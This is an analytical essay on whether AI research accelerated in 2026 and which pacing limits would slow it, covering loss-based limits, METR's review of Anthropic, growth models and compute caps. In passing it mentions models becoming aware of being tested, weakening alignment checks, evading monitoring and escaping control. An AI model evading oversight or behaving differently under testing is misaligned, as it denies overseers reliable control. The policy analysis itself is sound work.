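On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

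The slow period matters as much as the fast one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI's models learned to reason through hard problems, and Epoch AI's index rose steadily. Anyone who tracked only loss would have concluded that OpenAI was making almost no progress.

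The fast period is also in doubt. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this.

### A common limit on loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures to support his proposal for common limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that has a simpler source, training a predictor on an enormous amount of data. If surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, a measure of prediction gives companies a shared scale for general intelligence, however much of the research is done by AI. Pachocki accepted that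 publishing would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full the key paragraph, in which Pachocki identifies a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 as a danger zone. He expects further "transformative capabilities" there but does not know what they will be. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse, and models to become more aware of being tested. Developers would have to reach milestones before passing a limit, and his example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

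Objections came within hours. Davidmanheim argued that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. For example, suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative logarithms that add up to 900 for each. A model that cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90, while one that cuts it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's danger zone. OpenAI employees replied that they could easily adjust for this, and they are probably right, since a developer can divide by the number of characters instead.

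In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that a developer could surely make the loss worse on purpose while hardly harming the abilities it cares about, a problem that is harder to fix. Stein-Perlman also worried that methods would keep improving while developers waited at the limit.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own code. Kaplan values loss as a research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

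First, loss misses everything that a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's examples use AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
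| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by about 0.002, roughly a month of progress at OpenAI's speed in those years. The capability score rose by 22 points, or about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, because GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, even though it is clearly less capable.

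The second drawback is gaming, as Stein-Perlman points out. A developer could make its loss look worse, with almost no downside, by changing the training mix or the test format. Kaplan's third worry is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of misaligned behaviour may be greater. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice settings in which models attempt tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones helped to cause some recent incidents. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), citing Kaplan's article, adds that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

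Besides loss, Kaplan would track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two companies disagree less than they appear to in the exchange, because Pachocki had already written that the limits should use "perplexity and other measurements". Still, Kaplan's examples show that the limits would have to rely mainly on the other measurements, because a limit on loss would have covered almost none of the progress that mattered in 2024 and 2025.

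### Anthropic's figures about itself

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing three measurements, which cover AI's share of the research, the oversight of AI agents and the division of compute. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these measurements, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

All three can help explain a change of pace after someone else has detected it, but none measures the pace itself. The share of research that Claude "leads" could double without models improving any faster if a chip shortage held everyone up. The compute figures measure an input, and the oversight figures show how much control the company has over its agents.

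An earlier Anthropic staff survey also had problems. The company's February report on the risks of automated research relied partly on this survey, and METR (2026) reviewed the report in May. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

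### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's autumn study of Anthropic gave outsiders much better access than before, and it is the most direct measurement so far of how fast a single frontier company is moving. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time researchers inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment. However, it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

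METR plotted AECI scores against time, fitted one straight line up to October 2025 and a steeper one after it, and divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. From these results and evidence it could not publish, METR estimated that progress after October 2025 was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true ratio of 1.3 or 3.

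When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case part of the doubling comes from a poor baseline, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that the link between such scores and wider real-world ability is uncertain.

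Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. The material METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits compute between safety and capabilities. This is awkward because Anthropic says outsiders should be able to monitor that split. METR disclosed two possible sources of bias of its own. A team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR might lose future access if it criticized the redactions.

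METR says it is confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute. This doesn't settle Tadepalli's objection about AI's share of the credit, because that objection concerns compute for experiments. METR quotes one Anthropic researcher as answering, "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]".

People also disagree about the shape of the curve. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its Opus models, and the scores jumped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could support a single step at Mythos, with the same speed before and after, but that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay tried a curve with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The later speed was then 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times in a version that allowed ten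 weeks for Mythos to affect the research. So a jump accounts for some of the doubling, but most of the acceleration remains.

These details affect whether Anthropic meets a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress", which includes progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In its filing to go public, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. A ratio of 1.6 would leave it below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

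### Cotra's extrapolation and Naam's objection

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already passed the threshold and that the finding is more alarming than it sounds. Cotra did not work on the assessment and had not seen the redacted parts. Capability grows through better methods and more training compute. If compute is growing no faster than before, methods must be improving more than twice as fast for the overall rate of capability growth to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and compute for experiments count equally in finding better methods, and only labour has increased, then labour must have increased by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times.

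Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates a speedup of about ten times, as though every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff report a speedup of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. If the speedup compounds as better models make researchers faster still, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

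The agreement with the staff's own estimates shouldn't count for much, given what METR wrote in May about such surveys. The weakest step is assuming that the speedup compounds, because a twofold speedup today does not show that a fourfold one will follow. Anthropic redacted the evidence on bottlenecks, which would bear on this most directly, though METR did report that it saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

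Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenges the argument with data on the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from Epoch AI's index gave the best models of September 2026 an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the one implied by Google's. By those data, the models were 80% reliable only on tasks that would take a person up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI, or 9 at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

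The first of these findings concerns the level of AI capability, and the second concerns how fast it grows. If real work were always 100 times harder for AI than benchmark tasks, the real horizon would be 100 times shorter but would double just as often. The extrapolations would then be wrong about the current level but right about the pace. Only the June-to-October comparison contradicts the forecast pace, and it covers just four months. OpenAI's own figures do not suggest stagnation. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

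Critics replied that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead, and Naam has responded to both points in an addendum. The second point is hard to test because Anthropic has not published comparable data, and Naam calls this failure to publish irresponsible. Naam is right that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities. But Cotra's argument depends only on research having sped up at one company, and the short horizons at two others don't refute that.

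### How large a change would show

Now suppose that an agreement takes effect and somebody looks for the result on an index like Epoch AI's. The following numbers are assumptions. Frontier models come out eight times a year at equal intervals, each score falls about 3 points above or below the trend at random, and everyone knows that the speed before the agreement was 28 points a year. The analyst fits a straight line to the scores that come afterwards. The standard error of its slope, which is the typical size of the error in the measured speed, is

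$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the scatter of 3 points and the $t_i$ are the release dates in years. For eight releases in one year the sum is 0.656, so the standard error is $3/0.81 \approx 3.7$ points a year. By the usual convention, a change counts as real when it is about twice the standard error or more.

| Data after the agreement | Standard error (points a year) | Smallest fall that stands out | Does a fall from 28 to 14 show? | Does a fall of a fifth show? |
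|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 10.7 | 21 | No | No |
| One year | 3.7 | 7 | Yes | No |
| Two years | 1.3 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |

If the speed halved, the change would be obvious after a year, at nearly four standard errors. A fall of a fifth, from 28 to 22.4, would be only 1.5 standard errors, and scatter alone would produce an apparent change at least that large in about one year out of eight. A second year of data would cut the standard error by nearly two-thirds, because it would double the number of releases and spread them over a longer period.

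Real conditions are worse than those assumed in the calculation, partly because nobody knows the earlier speed exactly. dprkay reads METR's current trend as about 29 points a year, but METR's confidence interval would put the true figure anywhere between about 23 and 43, so a later measurement of 24 might not reflect any change. Releases also come in bunches, and several may share a base model and its errors, which leaves fewer independent data points than the calculation requires. A single large model such as Mythos can raise the measured speed for a year, and the absence of a successor can lower it, whether or not there is an agreement.

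If evaluators inside the companies could score 24 models a year, released or not, with the same scatter and independent errors, the standard error for one year would drop to 2.1, small enough to detect the fall of a fifth. This is a practical argument for Anthropic's plan to let evaluators in.

The effect of an agreement that limits only the acceleration is harder to detect, because the speed keeps rising. The analyst has to compare the scores with a forecast of what would have happened without the agreement. In the previous section's illustration, the speed starts at 28 and doubles every year without a limit, or every two years with one. The scores on the two paths differ by about 7 points after one year and 40 after two. A 40-point gap would be unmistakable if the forecast were reliable, but recent forecasts have been poor. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up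 progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate. With errors of that size, an analyst could miss the effect of a limit that worked or credit a limit that did nothing.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public indices cover only the models that companies release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three models Anthropic had not released, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. The gap between internal and public models is sometimes small. In METR's chart, dprkay finds two internal versions that differ from public models of the same date by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current speed.

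The delay between developing a model and releasing it distorts the measured pace only if the delay changes. If it stays constant, the public curve is the internal curve shifted by a few weeks. But if companies improved their best models by 28 points in a year while their release delay gradually grew by three months, the public index would rise by only 21 points. That would look like a 25% slowdown, although the research had not slowed.

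## Which limits would lower the speed, and which the acceleration

A government can only try to slow the index's rise indirectly, by limiting developers' inputs, such as training runs, chips or AI researchers. Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that any proposal that slows AI must either reduce one of the inputs or make developers use them less efficiently. The choice of input largely determines whether the speed falls, the acceleration falls, or neither does.

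### A model of research that feeds on its own results

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an economic model of innovation that Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it says that

$$g = \frac{\dot A}{A} = \delta\, R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

- $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. If $A$ doubles, a developer needs half as much training compute to reach a given capability.
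- $g$ is the growth rate of $A$, and $\dot A$ is the amount by which $A$ rises per unit of time.
- $R$ is the research input, meaning researchers (human or AI) and the compute for their experiments.
- $\lambda$ is the payoff from more research. It is often below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- $\beta$ is how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve.
- $\delta$ is a constant that sets the scale.

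Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year.

On an index like Epoch AI's, steady percentage growth in efficiency probably appears as a steady rise in points. So the growth rate $g$ can stand in for the speed of AI progress, and a rising $g$ means acceleration.

This example uses $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, which are chosen for convenience, not measured. If $R$ is fixed, each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{-0.4} \approx 0.76$. Progress continues but slows, because the same research team faces harder problems.

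If AI systems do all the research, doubling $A$ lets the same chips run roughly twice as many AI researchers of a given quality, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so progress speeds up whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. With $\lambda-\beta = 0.2$, each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.2} \approx 1.15$.

Start both cases from a year in which $A$ is tripling. With the feedback, the growth rate doubles in about 2.3 years; with $R$ fixed, it halves in the same time. (The equation with feedback would take $A$ to infinity after about four and a half years, so a shortage of chips, data or something else would have to intervene first.)

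Governments can't do much about $\lambda$ or $\beta$, but they can affect $R$ in two ways. A limit that halves $R$ once but then lets it keep rising with $A$ lowers the speed. The growth rate drops immediately to 66% of its original value, then climbs by 15% with each doubling and returns to its original value after three doublings. A limit that stops $R$ from rising with $A$ removes the acceleration, though it has no immediate effect on the speed.

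### How strong the feedback is

Researchers usually estimate the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, called the returns to research effort. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced new methods for estimating these returns. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an $r$ of about 1.25 for software, with $\lambda = 0.4$, $\beta = 0.32$ and a roughly tenfold uncertainty range for $\beta$. With those values, each doubling of $A$ raises the growth rate by only 6%, so an $r$ above 1 doesn't by itself mean a sudden explosion. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the returns might be high enough for runaway growth, but the evidence was not conclusive.

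For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\beta = 2.4$ for the whole economy. With those values, growth would fall by about two-thirds each time technology doubled, even if research effort doubled too. An $r$ above 1 would make software unusual.

More recent estimates of $r$ range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that if $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance at ten times today's pace within about 1.5 years of full automation. The paper's co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

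The condition that nothing else gets in the way is demanding. Ho and Whitfill (2025), who produced the estimates, warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the underlying data are weak. In the past, researchers and compute grew together. If about two-thirds of the gains came from compute, adding researchers without more compute gives only about a third of the return. That would reduce the range to about 0.4 to 0.6, well below 1.

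*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats labour and research compute as separate inputs. The effect of a chip shortage depends on whether labour can replace compute. A shortage would hardly slow a million AI researchers if they could work out on paper what today takes a large experiment, but it would slow them if they had to run the experiment. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

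*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds another condition. In its model, the returns through greater efficiency and the returns through greater capability must both exceed 1. Making AI researchers more efficient would therefore not be enough if they did not also become more capable.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the loop's strength more directly. They calculate that progress sustains its own acceleration if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. The loop would have to be about 1.6 times as strong to reach the threshold.

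Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates the shortfall at 5 to 10 times. Both estimates date from September, before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and both rely on limited public data. The larger shortfall seems harder to reconcile with METR's finding, though a company can speed up for a while even if the loop doesn't sustain itself.

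The loop could also run strongly for a while and then stall. AI might be good at improving one part of the training process and poor at another. For example, if the code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. The parts that AI can't improve then hold back the rest. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it would complicate any agreement triggered by a burst of acceleration.

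### The limits side by side

To compare limits, the example needs chips as well as methods. Let $K$ be the compute that goes into research, and suppose AI does all the research, so that $R$ is proportional to $K \times A$. Then

$$g \propto K^{0.6} A^{0.2}$$

Let $A$ initially triple each year, and let $K$ grow 3.3-fold a year, the estimated growth rate of the total stock of AI chips. The table gives the growth rate of $A$ as a multiple of today's rate.

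| Limit | On the first day | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Cap on the size of single training runs | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Freeze on research compute at today's amount | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Freeze on research compute at half of today's amount | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Cut in research's share of all compute from 64% to 15% | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| Ban on new data centres, if companies move customers' chips to research | 1.2 | 1.6 |
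| 60-day wait before a new model may do research | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Rule that only today's models may do research | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| The same rule plus a freeze on research compute | 1.0 | 0.69 |

These numbers exaggerate the feedback, because people still do much of the research. But even with that exaggeration, chips cause most of the acceleration in the first row. A 3.3-fold increase in $K$ roughly doubles the growth rate on its own, while the feedback on a fixed stock of chips adds about 30% over the year. In this example, an agreement aimed only at AI researchers would not address the larger cause.

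### Caps on single training runs

A cap on training runs limits the operations a developer may spend on one model. It does not appear in the equation for $g$. Capability depends on the product of $A$ and training compute, sometimes called effective compute, and the cap limits only training compute. When the cap first binds, training compute stops growing and the speed drops, but $A$ continues to grow. Estimates of algorithmic progress in Cunningham and colleagues range from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year, so training runs of a fixed size keep producing better models.

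The usual threshold is $10^{26}$ operations. Reaching it would take roughly 32,000 chips running for three months, if each performed $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 does in training.

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than this limit. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not stay under the limit by leaving out this second stage of training.

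If a treaty had banned training runs above $10^{26}$ operations from January 2026, Anthropic could still have trained most of its models for the year, but it might have lost the strongest ones. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the word "most" in Anthropic's disclosure doesn't rule out that Mythos and Fable, the company's largest models, used more. The disclosure also covers only one company, which believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

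Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOPs on its own misses capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called that number a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers. Since June it has recommended $10^{25}$.

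The lower threshold would catch more models, but it would not stay low enough for long. If efficiency triples every year, then in about two years a developer will need only $10^{25}$ operations to do what takes $10^{26}$ today. If efficiency grows tenfold every year, this will take one year. A treaty would need a threshold that falls on a schedule, and the signatories would need to monitor ever smaller clusters of chips. backslashN raises this concern because international plans that rely on monitoring large clusters assume that small ones can't produce anything dangerous.

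A training cap could also slow $A$ a little, because some methods are only worthwhile at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and 4-fold in one 100,000 times as large. A developer under a cap might never discover that such a technique was worth using. Davidson thinks the effect on a software explosion is probably small, given how companies are likely to measure their own progress, and asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

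Developers could get round the cap by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, in steps that they count as separate runs. They could also move compute from final runs to experiments. (A limit on pretraining loss would catch gains from better methods too, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, rank it below other pacing proposals.)

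### Caps and taxes on research compute

Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The other 90% went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. This larger part is the target of the proposal in Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, which has three layers:

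1. A hard cap on the total compute each company may spend on research in a year.
2. A tax below the cap that rises with the amount of research compute and exempts small developers.
3. A cap on single training runs, so that a company can't pour its whole allowance into one enormous model.

The cap is meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a model that escapes control. The tax is for harms that grow more gradually and that society needs time to adjust to. Regulators could raise the cap for a company with an approved safety case, meaning a documented argument that it can manage faster progress, which would give companies a reason to spend more on safety. (Calero has a separate tax for mass unemployment, on the use of the most capable models, but that would slow the spread of AI more than its improvement.)

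In the growth model, capping chips at today's amount removes the acceleration that comes from adding more. The feedback remains, because better methods still let the same chips run more AI researchers. If experiments are the bottleneck, the cap has a much larger effect, and $R$ may hardly rise at all. How well this policy would work therefore depends on the disputed question of how much compute limits research.

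A tax has a less predictable effect. It lets the most valuable research continue and prices out the rest. But as Calero notes, companies will pay more for compute as AI improves, so a fixed tax slows them less each year.

Larsen and Dean would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to research, rather than the amount. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on improving capabilities and 19% on serving customers. They estimate that limiting research to 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They doubt a year is enough and would use it to set up something more durable.

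A limit set as a share of a company's chips is easier for companies to accept than a fixed amount, since the rest of their chips can keep earning money. But the research compute it allows grows with the total stock. If a company's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, 15% of it will equal today's research compute after about fifteen months. In the table, the growth rate falls by more than half on the first day and returns to today's level a year later. The limit therefore cuts the speed sharply but leaves the acceleration in place. It may even help pay for later growth, because the chips that move to customers bring in revenue that buys more chips.

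Any of these limits needs a definition of research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one that leaves room for safety work and serving customers, and in doubtful cases they would rather count too much than too little. In the full version of the compute proposal, Dean and Larsen worry most that companies will use someone else's compute or do capabilities work under another label. Calero adds that a company might split into several, each with its own allowance, or call its research "inference", which normally means running finished models.

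Calero also concedes that a cap on each company mainly restrains the leaders. Followers could catch up, partly by copying published methods, and for some dangers, having many companies at the frontier is worse than having it advance quickly.

### A moratorium on data centres

A ban on new data centres is simple because it limits the growth of $K$ without requiring anyone to decide what counts as research, but it is also slow and blunt. Existing data centres would keep running, so the speed wouldn't fall at first, and companies could move chips from serving customers to research. In Larsen and Dean's example, moving all of them would raise research compute by about 30%. The ban also wouldn't limit improvements in the methods run on existing chips.

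Calero opposes a moratorium because it would restrict the use of AI as much as its development. It would hold back weaker models that society could learn from, and specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little danger. A ban in one country might also move construction to another. Still, in the growth model, a moratorium removes the largest source of acceleration, an effect its opponents tend to mention less than its crudeness.

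### Speed limits on automated research

The second of Amodei's essays lists five principles for legislation and treats "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" separately from pacing the frontier in general. In full recursive self-improvement, models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei regards this as the far end of a spectrum. At the near end is the use of models to filter data or speed up the arithmetic on chips, which AI companies have done for years and which he sees no reason to ban.

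A law would have to draw a line somewhere between the two. His 60- to 90-day waiting period for new models avoids defining how much automation is too much, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic's 14-day version could also get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026).

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the strength of the feedback from the delay before the laboratory starts using a better model for research. The waiting period changes only the delay.

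That makes it a limit on acceleration, though a rather weak one. When $A$ triples in a year, methods from 60 days ago are about 16% less efficient than the newest. When $A$ grows 27-fold in a year, they are about 42% less efficient. So the rule holds developers back only a little now, but more as progress speeds up. Amodei calls it a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor, and the comparison is fair with respect to the direction of the effect.

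*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the size of the rule's effect using the AI Futures Project's model of AI takeoff. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are longer than the wait itself because the rule applies to each new generation of models, but they are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

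A company could also reduce the effect by improving its models in steps too small for any new model to count as significantly more capable. If it already spends several weeks testing a new model before its researchers may use it, part of the wait adds no delay.

Stricter limits would hold $R$ down more. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal that companies use only older models for research, the feedback stops while the permitted models stay the same. This rule combined with a freeze on research compute is the only limit in the table under which the speed starts at today's level and ends the year lower. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments also consider limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period. That would cap the speed directly, whatever the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, if the parties could agree on a scale for capabilities.

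### Overhang and rebound

A limit also affects what happens after it ends. Suppose governments forbid developers to train anything more capable than today's best models for six months, and then lift the ban. Calero describes the sequence roughly as follows:

1. Developers stop at the ceiling, but chip makers keep producing more and better chips.
2. Researchers keep finding better methods, so a given capability costs less and less to reach.
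3. When the ban ends, the same money buys a much more capable model than before.
4. The prospect of a bigger jump attracts more money to the next training run.
5. Capabilities rise faster than they would have without the ban, until they have made up part of the lost ground.

The first two steps build up the overhang, and the last is the rebound. At the growth rates used above, chips increase 1.8-fold in six months and $A$ increases 1.7- to 3.2-fold, so the first training run after the ban could have three to six times as much effective compute as the last one before it.

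Calero argues against a short, early halt because there may be a later critical window in which time is more valuable. In this window, capability is just below the dangerous level, and models are strong enough for researchers to see what goes wrong and to use the models to help fix it.

Suppose the best models improve by 28 index points a year and the window runs from 28 to 42 points above today's best. Suppose also that the rebound raises the speed to 35 points a year.

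| Path | Enters the window (month) | Leaves it (month) | Months inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Six-month halt now, no rebound | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| Six-month halt now, then rebound | 15.6 | 20.4 | 4.8 |
| Six-month halt on entering the window, then rebound | 12 | 22.8 | 10.8 |
| Half speed throughout the window | 12 | 24 | 12 |

An early halt without a rebound delays the window by six months but doesn't lengthen it. With a rebound, the world spends less time in the window than it would have without the halt. Halving the speed inside the window doubles the time spent there.

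Nobody knows where the window begins, so Calero would start slowing before it and adjust the limit as evidence comes in. The slowdown should still allow some progress, which releases part of the overhang. During a long halt, the overhang grows, so more countries and smaller companies can afford to exceed the limit, and each stands to gain more by doing so.

Different limits also build up different overhangs. If only training runs are capped, methods keep improving at full speed, so the rebound can be large when the cap ends. A cap on research compute slows the improvement of methods, so the overhang is mostly accumulated chips.

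### When an early halt still helps

The rebound is probably weaker than the simplest version of the argument implies. Calero accepts that capabilities don't return all the way to their old path. In the third row of the table, models still leave the window more than two months later than with no limit, which is a gain for anyone who cares mainly about the date of arrival. Developers also can't use an overhang at once. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more.

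The argument depends on chips piling up, which may not happen. AI companies are already short of compute, so a pause in training might only free chips for customers who are waiting for them. Over several years, weaker demand would also slow the chip industry, which improves largely by producing in volume. Calero raises both points but is unsure how much weight to give them.

The feedback loop is another reason to doubt overhang arguments, which usually assume that methods keep improving at the old rate during a halt. That was reasonable when people did all the research. If AI does most of it, a halt that also covers models inside the companies keeps them from developing AI that is better at research, so $A$ grows more slowly than it would have. A halt on public releases alone would not have this effect.

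Governments could also use the time before the window to write laws, train inspectors and negotiate, none of which requires a more capable model. If those tasks take longer than the window lasts, an early halt may be the only way to finish them in time.

Calero names four conditions under which a halt could still be the right choice: harm arrives suddenly at some level of capability, preparation is hardly more productive near the danger than far from it, there are no good warning signs, or preparation takes more time than slower progress can provide. Three of the four apply to Häggström's driver in the fog, who can't see the edge, will get no warning of it, and will fall suddenly.

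## What US and Chinese leaders have agreed on AI, and what happened to the pace afterwards

As of early December 2026, the US and Chinese governments have agreed to discuss AI, warn each other about accidents, and keep people in charge of some military decisions. The published results of their talks include none of the limits in the previous section.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed on AI | How the two accounts compare |
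|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 (officials) | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Each side publicised its own complaint |
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nearly identical |
| Busan, October 2025 (Trump and Xi) | Nothing | Xi mentioned AI as a field for cooperation; the White House's list of results left it out |
| Beijing, May 2026 (Trump and Xi) | A government dialogue on AI | China announced it without details; Bessent described a narrow aim |
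| Washington, September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | The dialogue again, and a channel for AI incidents | Nearly identical, except for the name of the technology |
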